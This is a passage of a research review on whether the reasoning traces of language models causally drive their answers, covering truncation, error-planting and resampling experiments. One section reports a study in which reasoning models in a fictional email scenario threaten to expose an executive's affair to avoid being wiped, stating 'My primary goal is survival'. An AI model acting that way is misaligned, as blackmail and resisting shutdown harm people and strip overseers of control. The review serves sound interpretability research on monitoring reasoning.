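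The 2023 findings also come from traces of about four sentences. Greenblatt's test of Claude Opus 4.5 showed that the result with dots no longer holds for every model. With reasoning models, whose traces can run to thousands of tokens, researchers now cut traces to find out how much of the text comes after the answer has settled.

### Answers that settle before the trace ends

On most measurements, much of a model's performance survives when its trace is cut short. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) cut traces that averaged 2,391 tokens. Over 90% of correct solutions stayed correct with three-quarters of the trace, roughly 75% with half, and nearly 50% with a quarter. Shorter traces also turned more of the originally wrong answers into right ones, which the paper attributes to redundant steps that mislead the model. Some of these corrections may be luck, since a model that solves a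 problem half the time will often get it right on a second attempt even with the full trace.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the sentence at which each answer settles. They cut traces from three open reasoning models after every sentence, forced an answer, and recorded the model's confidence, measured as the probability of the answer's first token. Suppose the confidence is 0.10 with no trace, and then 0.15, 0.20, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92 after successive sentences. The largest rise, 0.65, comes with the third sentence. They call that sentence the commitment boundary:

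$$i^* = \arg\max_i\,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

where pᵢ is the confidence after sentence i. Every trace has a largest rise somewhere, so the definition alone proves nothing. But in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the next largest, and in every trace confidence stayed high from that point on. The boundary came after 43–68% of the trace for gpt-oss-20b, depending on the task, and after only 13–23% for Google's gemma-4-26B.

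Before the boundary, many traces contained confident guesses that the model later dropped. On competition mathematics, gpt-oss-20b's traces with such guesses were more than twice as long as those without them. Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it.

To test that description, they altered numbers on either side of the boundary in gpt-oss-20b's traces for AIME 2025, a hard mathematics contest. When they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they altered the same share after it. When they altered half the numbers, the model kept its answer in 27% of runs for changes before the boundary and 72% for changes after it.

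The gap is large, but the comparison is uneven. When the experimenters altered the early part, they also removed the later part, so the model had no sound text to rely on. When they altered the later part, the whole derivation remained. Even so, making half the numbers in the later part wrong changed 28% of answers, so that part does affect some answers. The model may have copied a corrupted restatement of the answer near the end, but it would still have been using that part of the trace.

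Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared three ways of finding out what a model will answer before it finishes. Most of them work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks. They tested two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on multiple-choice questions:

- Forced answers came from cutting the trace and taking the model's probabilities for the four options.
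- Probes, small classifiers that they trained on the model's hidden states, predicted the final answer without interrupting the model.
- A reader, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, looked at the text so far and named the answer it pointed to, or replied that it did not yet point to one.

On MMLU, which mostly requires recall, forced answers and probes were accurate from the start, while the reader could not identify the answer until later. When asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, although the probe had assigned more than 90% probability to one option before the trace began. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together.

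Boppana and colleagues express the difference as a rate, which is near zero when each further stretch of trace helps the reader about as much as the probe. For DeepSeek-R1 the rate was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast was much smaller for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227. They call the reasoning on easy questions performative, meaning that the model keeps writing as though undecided after its answer is fixed. Some of the delay comes from the reader's instructions, which required it to withhold an answer until the text supported one, whereas a forced answer could draw on anything the model knew.

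The probe results on model size support Lanham and colleagues' findings. On MMLU, the probes detected the answer earlier in the trace for large models than for small ones, which needed more of the trace to work it out.

The two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about what determines when an answer settles. Boppana and colleagues emphasise question difficulty, while Scalena and colleagues find that the model family matters more. This may be because Scalena and colleagues dropped every question that the model could answer correctly without a trace, and Boppana and colleagues found the most performative reasoning on those questions. The answer settles even later by other measures. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) estimates that steps lose their influence at 70–85% of the trace, on tasks with 8 to 16 steps.

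### Cut traces that do worse than none

Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) found in *Broken Chains* that models sometimes did much worse with a cut trace than with no reasoning. They measured how many tokens each of four models normally used on AIME problems, then limited the model to 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of that number. In a separate condition, they told the models to answer without any reasoning.

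| Model | Token limit | Without reasoning | With cut reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50% | 53% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30% | 47% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 67% | 17% |

The percentages fit a set of 30 problems, so 53% against 17% would be 16 solved against 5. Grok 4.1, by contrast, still solved 83% of the problems with a tenth of its usual tokens, and Su and colleagues don't explain why. Format also mattered at the 30% limit, where Gemini solved 43% when it reasoned in program code and none when it reasoned in plain-language comments.

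Su and colleagues suggest that an unfinished argument misleads the model. For instance, the argument might introduce a quantity without working it out, and the model then makes up the rest. Another possibility is that the model runs out of tokens in the middle of its reasoning and never writes an answer, so the attempt counts as wrong. Early answering avoids this problem because the experimenter stops the trace and then asks for an answer, but *Broken Chains* describes a token limit with no such request afterwards. Telling the model to skip the reasoning also avoids the problem, so it could lead to higher scores than cutting the reasoning short even if partial reasoning did no harm.

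Missing answers have distorted other experiments of this kind. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) reports that with a limit of 128 tokens on school-level word problems, nearly all the cut traces contained no answer. At 512 tokens, accuracy was 99.0% for traces that finished and 31.8% for those that did not, although harder problems also tend to need more tokens. In *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), a limit of 1,024 tokens made reasoning appear to protect a model from committing to a wrong answer. Of 35 attempts with no committed answer, 31 had been cut off before the reasoning finished, and the apparent protection disappeared at a limit of 4,096 tokens. A fair test of whether partial reasoning misleads a model would force an answer after every cut and compare it with a forced answer after an empty trace.

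### Whether the prefix helped or the budget sufficed

An experimenter can also let the model continue from the cut for a limited number of tokens instead of demanding an answer at once. If the model then usually succeeds, the text before the cut might contain an insight that made the problem solvable. But the model may also have succeeded because the remaining work fit within the limit. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, a problem that takes 4,000 tokens to solve will look impossible from the start and easy from token 3,000, even if there was no key insight in between.

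Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, separates these explanations by also letting the model start afresh with the same total number of tokens. Let p(t; B) be the success rate when the model continues from a cut at token t with B more tokens, and R(C) the success rate of new attempts with C tokens. The advantage of the prefix is

$$\text{adv}(t) = p(t; B) - R(t + B)$$

Suppose a model has written 3,072 tokens and, given another 1,024, succeeds in three of four continuations. Each continuation has 4,096 tokens of reasoning in total, so the fair comparison is with new attempts that are also given 4,096. If two of four new attempts succeed, the prefix's advantage is 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25. If three succeed, the advantage is zero, and the prefix was worth no more than the same amount of fresh reasoning. If the new attempts were given only 1,024 tokens and all failed, the prefix would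 appear to raise the success rate from 0 to 75%, but that difference would include the benefit of the extra tokens.

Bulut applied this control to 89 mathematics problems and two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, giving 178 problem-model pairs. He cut each trace at points from 16 to 8,192 tokens and sampled four continuations of up to 1,024 tokens from each cut. He counted a pair as dependent on the prefix if at least three-quarters of the continuations succeeded at two neighbouring cuts, the advantage was at least 0.5, and new attempts with 4,096 tokens did not reach that success rate. One pair qualified. Ministral had seemed to make breakthroughs partway through several traces, but with a budget of 4,096 tokens it solved the same problems from the first 16 tokens.

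The figure of 1 in 178 understates how common dependence on the prefix was. In 84 pairs the model never reached the required success rate, and in another 43 it reached it within the first 16 tokens, so a later part of the trace could have made the difference in only 51 pairs. The estimates are also rough, because most cuts were tested with only four attempts. A model with a true success rate of 50% will succeed in at least three of four attempts 31% of the time.

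Bulut also examined 13 problems on which Ministral succeeded reliably only when it continued from the last cut. In nine of them he could match the total budget exactly, and continuing did better than restarting in all nine, with a median advantage of 0.31. He had selected these problems because the continuations did well, which probably inflates the advantage somewhat. In the other four he had to give restarting a slightly smaller budget, and continuing did better in two and tied in two.

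The two results are compatible because a prefix can help without being necessary. New attempts with up to 8,192 tokens reached the 75% success rate on 11 of the 13 problems, so on most of them the model did not depend on one particular line of thought. Bulut calls the prefix's effect compression, meaning that the model reaches the same success rate with fewer tokens overall.

These results don't show that the model could do without reasoning, because it also writes a trace in a new attempt, so the control compares one piece of reasoning with another. Among the problems in the later part of the study that Ministral did not solve almost at once, the share it could solve from scratch rose from 0% with 1,024 tokens to 79% with 8,192. Gemma's share stayed at 10–12%. Ministral needed a long trace to solve these problems, but it seldom needed a specific one.

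### What an unchanged answer leaves open

The rest of a trace may check the answer even when the answer no longer changes, though researchers often conclude that it did nothing. Suppose that halfway through 100 traces, a model has the right answer in 80 and a wrong one in 20. A perfect check would correct the 20 wrong answers and leave the other 80 alone, while a useless check would leave all 100 alone. Most answers stay the same in either case, so researchers can tell the two apart only by looking at the 20 wrong ones.

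Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined what eight reasoning models wrote after first reaching a possible answer to a mathematics problem. More than 90% of the later passages ended with the same answer as before, and generally fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer took up 17–48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. If a model's first answer is right on 80% of problems, a gain of 2 points corrects, on balance, a tenth of its errors, so the extra text helps, though only a little for its length. The models also rechecked more on easy problems than on hard ones, where there were more errors to find.

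Models make some checks before they reach a complete answer, so a count that starts from the first answer misses them. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) reports that when a model checks an intermediate step and explicitly corrects it, the share of correct steps rises from 64% to 84%. Corrected steps were also more likely than the originals to lead to the right final answer (20% versus 5%).

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) addresses the objection by examining 1,704 late steps in 314 traces. The model's preferred answer never changed during these steps, and the paper argues that real checking would have produced at least a few revisions. But it examined only steps already classed as confabulated, and a check that overturned an answer might never have received that label. One result from Kang and colleagues has a similar problem. When they stopped traces at an early correct answer, the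 model gave a different final answer less than 0.5% of the time, but they had kept only traces in which the correct answer came up more than six times.

The probability of an answer can change even when it remains the most likely one. If the model gives B a probability of 0.55 halfway through the trace and 0.95 at the end, a method that records only the most likely answer shows no change, even though the second half raises the chance of sampling B by 40 percentage points. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their method. They also point out that asking for an answer pushes the model to give one when it might otherwise have continued reasoning.

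Stopping the reasoning early is a more practical test. Boppana and colleagues ended DeepSeek-R1's reasoning as soon as the probe was 95% confident. This saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU while keeping 97% of the accuracy, and about a third of the tokens on GPQA-Diamond with no loss of accuracy. When Scalena and colleagues stopped a model early on logic puzzles, accuracy fell from 97% to 86% for a saving of only 6%, although their probe sometimes stopped the model before the boundary. Goodfire concedes in *Reasoning Theater*, its summary for general readers, that if only accuracy matters, a model may be right to continue after it is confident.

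The end of a trace can also affect more than that trace's answer. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, hid passages from a small model one at a time while it added numbers, and measured the effects on later steps as well as on the answer. Hiding headings and restatements of the problem had little effect on either. Kang and colleagues found that late text can help train another model even though it hardly ever changes the answer in its own trace. They trained two models on traces that stopped at the first correct answer or continued to the sixth, with the same total number of tokens. Training on the longer traces gave accuracy about 4 points higher, and nearly all of the gain came from better first answers.

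An experimenter can test whether the later part of a trace works as a check by putting an error in the early part and letting the model continue. Scalena and colleagues did not include this condition. They altered the early part and then removed the rest, so the model had no chance to correct the error. If a model that continues does correct the wrong number, its later reasoning can prevent a wrong answer, even though cutting that reasoning from a sound trace has no effect.

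## Changing or resampling a single step

To find out what one step of a trace does, an experimenter can replace it with an altered version and let the model continue from there. The experimenter can also delete the step, have the model write many alternatives, and compare the answers that follow with those that follow the original step. Editing gives the experimenter full control over the new text, but the model might never have written it. Resampling avoids this problem because the model writes every replacement, though the experimenter can't control what it writes.

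### Planting an error

Jia and Mu used edits to test Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open model from Google with 9 billion parameters. They took questions from GSM8K, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult puzzles in logic, language and arithmetic, and kept the 7,691 that the model answered correctly in three or more steps. In each trace they altered one step, removed everything after it and let the model finish. Lanham and colleagues' test with added mistakes worked in much the same way, but Jia and Mu varied the error systematically, using seven kinds of edit. On GSM8K they changed a number or swapped an operator, such as a plus for a minus. On MMLU and BBH they did one of the following:

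- asserted a wrong answer with great confidence
- ruled out the correct answer
- reversed a conclusion
- inserted a misleading analogy
- contradicted a factual claim

These edits, made a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the trace, gave 21,238 continuations with a clear outcome. Suppose a trace contains the step 5 + 3 = 8 and the edit changes it to 5 + 7 = 12. The model may ignore the error and continue with 8, correct it explicitly by writing that the problem has a 3 and not a 7, or follow it and answer 12.

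| | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before editing | 86.5% | 74.8% | 57.9% |
| Ignored the error | 94.5% | 41.5% | 37.4% |
| Corrected it | 1.6% | 36.3% | 21.7% |
| Followed it | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |

Jia and Mu conclude that the model's answers depend on the trace on hard tasks but not on easy ones. The model also followed early errors more often (33.5%) than errors in the middle (27.4%) or late in the trace (22.5%), even though an early error leaves more room for a correction.

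Whether a continuation counted as ignoring or correcting the error depended heavily on the instructions to the judge, Anthropic's Claude Haiku. A model that silently computes with the right number after an edit could fall under either label. Jia and Mu had the judge relabel the 15,336 continuations that did not follow the error, using four versions of the prompt, and the share labelled as ignoring ranged from 4% to 89%. Two human annotators also labelled 500 continuations. Of the 119 that the paper counts as corrections, they labelled 86 as ignoring. The correction rates in the table are therefore probably too high.

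The last row is safer because it depends on the final answer, but it has problems too. The annotators checked 35 BBH continuations that a simple rule had marked as following the error, and found that 40% had reached the right answer, which the scoring program had failed to recognise. In a small random sample, they labelled 24% of BBH continuations as following the error, compared with 44% under the paper's labels. They found 15% for MMLU and none for GSM8K, so the order of the tasks stays the same but the differences are smaller. A wrong answer also doesn't prove that the planted error caused it, since a model near the limit of its ability may go wrong after any disturbance. Continuing from a harmless rewording of the same step would show how often that happens.

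### Difficulty or the kind of edit

GSM8K was both the easiest task and the only one with edited numbers and operators, so either could explain the low rate there. Jia and Mu therefore tried both kinds of edit on GSM8K and on BBH's multistep arithmetic, which is much harder. The model followed these shares of the errors:

| Kind of edit | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers and operators | 3.9% | 64.5% |
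| Misleading text | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Misleading text had only slightly more effect on GSM8K than edited numbers did, so the kind of edit does not explain the low rate. On the harder problems, the rate was 61 points higher with edited numbers and 12 points higher with misleading text. The size of the error hardly mattered, since adding 1 to a number had about as much effect as doubling it.

Jia and Mu also fitted a regression to 28,584 continuations and attributed 98.8% of what it explains to difficulty and only 0.8% to the kind of edit. That split is misleading, because the kind of edit makes a difference of 46 points on multistep arithmetic. The regression treats multistep arithmetic as its own difficulty level, the highest, and includes only number edits at that level, so much of the difference appears as an effect of difficulty. The kind of edit evidently matters when it damages the calculation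 the task requires. On BBH's logic and counting problems, the model followed edited numbers slightly less often than misleading text.

A comparison within MMLU gives better evidence that difficulty matters, since every question there has four options and received the same five kinds of edit. The model followed 7.5% of errors in high-school psychology, where it answers 93% of questions correctly, and 52.2% in college mathematics, where it answers 36% correctly. But guessing alone would give 25%. If the model knew some answers and guessed the rest, more than half of its correct answers in college mathematics were lucky guesses, which almost any edit can change. Part of the pattern may therefore reflect unstable answers rather than greater reliance on the reasoning. The college mathematics figure also comes from only 90 continuations, with up to 15 per question.

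Like Gemma, Llama 3.1 8B followed the fewest errors on GSM8K (12%), more on MMLU (63%) and the most on BBH (66%). DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, followed far fewer, at 5.1%, 2.7% and 16.8% respectively. Its low MMLU figure still fits the pattern of following more errors where accuracy is lower, because the model was more accurate on MMLU (52%) than on GSM8K (39%). Jia and Mu, however, describe that figure as a break in the pattern.

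They attribute the low rates to a checking habit the model acquired in training. A simpler explanation may be that the model took the correct value from its main reasoning. They edited the numbered steps that this model writes after that reasoning, so the model could have done this if the reasoning was still in the context.

### Letting the model rewrite the step

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured a sentence's importance by letting the model replace it. They used a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters and ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each sentence in 20 traces, they generated 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 in which the model wrote a new one at that point. Often the new sentence means the same as the old one, and the comparison then reveals little. They therefore kept only the replacements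 that an automatic measure of similarity rated as different in meaning:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\big\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

Here Sᵢ is the original sentence and Tᵢ its replacement, A is the answer after the original and A′ the answer after the replacement, and ≉ means "differs in meaning from". The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart:

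$$D_{\text{KL}}[\,p' \,\|\, p\,] = \sum_a p'(a)\,\ln\frac{p'(a)}{p(a)}$$

One of the problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and each of the other four takes four digits. Counting four digits for every 6 gives 20, which is wrong. Suppose the model proposes converting the number to decimal as a check, and 80% of continuations then answer 19 while the rest answer 20. When the model replaces this sentence 100 times, 60 of the new versions propose the same check and again lead to 19 in 80% of cases. The other 40 do something else and lead to 19 only half the time. With these invented figures, the sentence's importance is 0.04 if the experimenter counts all 100 replacements and 0.22 if the experimenter counts only the 40 that differ.

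Under resampling, sentences that set out a plan or turned back from an earlier idea mattered most. When Bogdan and colleagues instead forced an answer after each sentence, calculations seemed to matter most. A plan does little for an immediate answer because the model has not carried it out yet. A calculation can change the immediate answer a lot, but it has little importance under resampling if the model would have done it anyway.

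Resampling takes a lot of compute. The traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, so one trace needs more than 14,000 continuations, or roughly 30 million tokens. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) criticizes resampling for this compute use and for rewriting everything after the step, which makes it hard to trace how one step affects another. Bogdan and colleagues also tried the more direct method of blocking the model's access to one sentence at a time and measuring the effect on later ones. The two methods agreed only loosely, with an average rank correlation of 0.20.

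### Ideas that come back

The model may bring up a deleted idea again a few sentences later. If it was going to propose the decimal conversion anyway, replacing the first sentence that mentions the conversion only delays the proposal. That sentence then seems unimportant even if the answer depends on the idea.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore delete the idea again each time it returns. After resampling, they look for the new sentence closest in meaning to the original, and if it is close enough, they resample again from there. The number of rounds that the idea survives is its resilience. Their extended measure, which they call importance++, uses only continuations in which nothing like the original sentence appears at any later point:

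$$\text{importance++}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \ge i)\;\big\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

They applied it to a fictional scenario in which a model that handles a company's email learns that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Four reasoning models sometimes threatened to expose him. Their traces included statements such as "My primary goal is survival", but these disappeared after one to four rounds, and their importance++ was only about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that formed a plan were harder to remove and mattered more. On the original measure, all kinds of sentence had looked about equally important.

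Macar and colleagues suggest that the statements about survival justify the threat rather than cause it. They add that their method cannot rule out a motive the model never writes down. Deleting a sentence about survival also leaves the planned wipe in the prompt.

The high scores for plans are less informative than they look, because Importance++ selects continuations by what the model writes later. If the model never again writes anything resembling a plan to expose the affair, it can hardly end up threatening to do so, and the plan gets a high score almost by definition. Unlike Importance++, the original measure is a fair experiment, because chance alone decides which replacement follows a given opening.

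### Outside edits and the model's own sentences

Macar and colleagues also tested whether the source of an inserted sentence matters. In the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing, they inserted sentences that expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern or suggested an alternative. The off-policy sentences were handwritten, or came from another model or from the same model in a different context. To get on-policy sentences, they sampled next sentences from the model at that point and kept those with the intended meaning. Off-policy insertions changed the behaviour very little on average, while on-policy insertions had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail.

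Edits from outside can therefore make a trace seem to matter less than it does. A handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" may fit the context badly, and the model can carry on as though it were not there. But origin may not fully explain why handwritten sentences and the model's own differ in effect. The model's own expressions of doubt can be more specific, such as a remark that its current idea is speculative, and the model produces them only where it already has some tendency to doubt its plan.

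The contrast is weaker in mathematics. On competition problems from the MATH dataset, 32% of resampled sentences had no visible effect on the text that followed, compared with 9% of handwritten ones. In the blackmail scenario, the figures were 11% for resampled sentences and 25% for handwritten ones. In MATH, the average effect on the surrounding text was still slightly larger for resampled sentences, at 3.8 on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with about 3.5 for the others.

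All of Jia and Mu's edits are off-policy, and they concede that no model would spontaneously write some of them. They defend the edits as a stand-in for wrong information from outside the model, such as a faulty document or another program's output. The edits are a reasonable way to study how a model handles bad input, but they may be a poor guide to how it uses steps it wrote itself.

Testing one step at a time can also miss an influence that builds up gradually. Macar and colleagues applied transplant resampling, the method used in the medical study, to 40 traces in which a professor's hint had led a model to a wrong answer but was never mentioned. As the transplanted opening grew longer, the probability of the hinted answer usually rose gradually, with no single decisive sentence. Conversely, a sentence can predict an answer almost perfectly while barely affecting it. When a small model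 screened résumés, 99% of the traces containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in a rejection, but the sentence had a minuscule effect because the earlier text had already determined the decision.

### When the answer survives an edit

If the final answer stays the same after an edit, it is tempting to conclude that the model did not use the step. An experiment at Brown University shows how badly this inference can fail. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, had gpt-oss-20b add pairs of three-digit numbers, using 256 traces in a fixed format modelled on its usual working. For 111 + 435, the trace includes these sums:

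$$111 + 400 = 511, \qquad 511 + 30 = 541, \qquad 541 + 5 = 546$$

The number 511 appears twice, as the result of one sum and as the start of the next. The experimenters changed it and checked whether the model adjusted the 541 to match:

| What they changed | Model adjusted the next result |
|---|---|
| 511 as a result only | 9.4% |
| 511 as the start of the next sum only | 21.1% |
| Both copies | 100% |

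The model always follows its own intermediate result when the two copies of it agree, but when they disagree, it usually relies on something else, probably the numbers in the question. Someone who edited only one copy would therefore wrongly conclude that the model mostly ignores its intermediate result.

Kang and colleagues then examined how the model makes this switch by manipulating its attention, which determines how much information each token takes from each earlier token. They recorded the attention patterns on 20 problems without edits and imposed them on the model while it processed edited traces. When they changed 511 only at the start of the next sum, the model adjusted its result 73.3% of the time, up from 21.1%. Imposing patterns from edited problems gave only 14.7%, so the procedure itself did not cause the increase. The edit apparently makes the model shift its attention away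 from the altered number and use a backup route, which may contribute much less when nothing is wrong. Fixed attention also limits the model's ability to check the number against the rest of the text, so 73.3% may not be the rate at which the model relies on that number in ordinary use.

In another experiment, Kang and colleagues let the model write the rest of the trace after an edit. Two people labelled 60 continuations, and a language model labelled all 3,072:

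| What the model did | Human labels | Model labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed out the error and corrected it | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Added a step that cancelled the error | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Kept the error, then gave the right answer anyway | 13.3% | 6.0% |
| Followed the error to a wrong answer | 3.3% | 11.7% |

When 500 is planted as an error, the model might write −325 next, which brings the total back to the correct sum. In another trace, it carried the error through to 598 + 3 = 601 and then gave the correct answer, 901. Both cases suggest that the model already had the answer from somewhere other than its written working. An explicit correction suggests that the model uses its working closely enough to find a mistake, though it may only have detected a conflict with an answer it already had.

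The final answer stays correct in the first three rows of the table, so checking only that answer can't distinguish them. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) plants an error such as 3 + 4 = 6, then checks both the later reasoning and the final answer. This can show whether the model corrected the error in its written reasoning or gave the right answer after reasoning that was still wrong.

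Three-digit addition is easy enough that the model may not need a trace, so backup routes may be unusually common. This could also explain part of Jia and Mu's pattern. On GSM8K, Gemma may well use its written steps when they are sound and recompute from the question when an edit damages one. On harder arithmetic it may have no backup, so it follows the error. How often a model follows errors would then depend on whether it has a backup as well as on whether it normally uses the trace.

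### Decorative steps

*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) removed individual steps from finished traces, or replaced them with filler or a paraphrase, and left the rest intact. In the vast majority of cases, this had no meaningful effect on whether the model could reach the correct answer. Long traces contain a good deal of repetition, and the paper attributes the result to this redundancy.

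*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tries to quantify the redundancy. It argues that if a trace contains k independent routes to the answer, removing one step can break at most 1/k of them. Removing a step changed the answer 37% of the time for a model from the company MiniMax, so the paper infers that the model had about three routes. This does not follow, because if each of the three routes were sufficient, breaking one would leave two others and the answer would never change.

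Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, look for redundant steps by testing each step twice. They slightly change the numbers in a step, force an answer immediately afterwards, and measure the change in the probability of the model's original answer. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in all the earlier steps changed too. Their True-Thinking Score (TTS) averages the sizes of the two effects:

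$$\text{TTS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\,|p_{\text{intact}}(s) - p_{\text{intact}}(s')| + |p_{\text{changed}}(s) - p_{\text{changed}}(s')|\,\Big)$$

where s is the original step, s′ the altered one, and p the probability of the original answer with the earlier steps intact or changed. Take a step that checks a result the model has already found. With sound earlier steps, altering the check might lower the probability only from 0.95 to 0.94. With damaged earlier steps, the sound check might give 0.60 and the altered one 0.20. The score is then (0.01 + 0.40)/2 = 0.205, whereas an ordinary edit would have shown an effect of just 0.01.

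Even on this measure, many steps seem to have almost no effect. Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On MATH, nearly 60% of steps from Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, as were about 35% from Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% from Nemotron3-Super-120B. In some of these steps, the model appeared to verify its work.

These shares are probably too high, because the method forces an answer immediately after the step. Early in a trace, the model may give its eventual answer a probability near zero whichever numbers the step contains. The step then counts as decorative even if all the later work builds on it. Changing numbers is also a poor way to test sentences that set out a plan, which were the kind that mattered most in *Thought Anchors*.

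Zhao and colleagues checked their scores by deleting steps. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy when they deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps, but its accuracy fell quickly when they deleted the highest-scoring ones. However, the model had written the remaining steps with the deleted ones still in its context, so the remaining steps may include results it got from the deleted ones.

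A training experiment gives stronger evidence that much of the text is unnecessary. After training on shortened traces, a smaller Nemotron model had to write its own reasoning from scratch. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88%, while its traces shrank from 732 tokens to 488, a reduction of a third. (The paper reports a 66% reduction, but that is roughly the share that remained.)

A step can also have an effect in an unexpected direction. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* altered one step, cut the rest, and measured the correct answer's lead over the closest alternative. On a set of logic puzzles, the lead fell by 84% for Llama 3.1 8B but grew by 52.5% for Gemma-2-9B, which solved 99% of the puzzles. The paper concludes that Gemma's trace only rationalises an answer reached by other means. But altering the step changed Gemma's lead by about half, so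 the text clearly has some influence, even if the model would do better without it. Zhao and colleagues ignore the direction of an effect for this reason.

Zhao and colleagues also tried to make models use steps they had been ignoring. They computed the average difference between hidden states at high-scoring and low-scoring steps. When altering a step had left the model's answer correct, they added this difference to the hidden states at that step. At the most responsive layer, this made a Qwen model answer 55% of contest problems wrongly, compared with 4% for a random change of the same size. The model may have started to use the altered numbers, but the test counted any wrong answer, not only the one those numbers would lead to, so damage to the model's reasoning could also explain the result. Damage would not as easily explain a further test, on cases where a model had written a correct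 check but still answered wrongly because of earlier errors. Adding the same difference at the check led to the right answer in up to 51% of these cases.

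## Making the trace longer or shorter

Editing one step usually has little effect on a trace's length, but experimenters can also change the length directly. Developers care about the result because every token costs money. Unaltered traces give conflicting evidence about the effect of length. Models write longer traces on harder questions, but among several attempts at the same question, the shorter ones tend to be right more often.

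### Length in natural traces

Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, measured both patterns in four open reasoning models. Each model made 20 attempts at each of 90 competition mathematics problems. For every problem, they scored the attempt with the shortest trace, the one with the longest, and a random one:

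| Model | Shortest | Random | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

Nemotron's shortest traces averaged about 7,100 tokens and its longest about 19,100. Hassid and colleagues excluded attempts that hit the limit of 32,768 tokens, so missing answers do not explain the gap in accuracy. Choosing the longest trace lowers accuracy more consistently than choosing the shortest raises it. On GPQA-Diamond, DeepSeek-R1 scored 75.8% with its shortest traces and 76.2% with random ones, but 63.1% with its longest.

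In the same data, traces were much longer on harder problems. When Hassid and colleagues sorted the mathematics problems into thirds by how often Nemotron solved them, its traces averaged 5,700 tokens on the easiest third and 16,600 on the hardest. Within the middle third, its correct attempts averaged 11,400 tokens and its wrong ones 17,100. On the hardest third of GPQA-Diamond, however, correct traces were as long as wrong ones or slightly longer for all four models.

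A trace can also be too short. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 attempt each of 30 AIME problems 50 times and grouped the attempts by trace length. On some problems, accuracy rose with length up to a point and then fell. They found the same pattern when the model multiplied numbers of 7 to 11 digits. With up to six digits it always succeeded, and with more than 12 it almost always failed, regardless of trace length. Marjanović and colleagues add that their results are not evidence against giving a model more tokens for a problem it cannot solve with a short trace.

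*To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found such a curve mainly on questions that a model solves between 25% and 75% of the time. Some of this is unavoidable, since accuracy can hardly vary on a question that the model nearly always gets right or wrong. The position of the peak, near the average length of the correct answers, may also be partly an artefact. He, Zhou and colleagues standardised the lengths for each question using its correct answers, and if a question has only a few correct answers, that step alone pulls their lengths towards the centre.

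None of these comparisons changes the length of a trace. Feng and colleagues picked the shortest of 64 attempts at each AIME 2025 problem, which raised accuracy for most of their models, and they present this as causal evidence. But picking an attempt does not shorten it, so the result shows only that length is a useful guide to which answer to submit. Hassid and colleagues use length this way by running several attempts in parallel, stopping them all when three have finished, and taking a vote. They also found that wrong attempts contain more words such as "wait" and "alternatively", so many of them probably ran long because of false starts, and cutting those short would most likely still give a wrong answer.

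### Ways of setting the length

Researchers have several ways to make a trace longer or shorter, and each can change something else as well:

| Method | What the experimenter does | What else may change |
|---|---|---|
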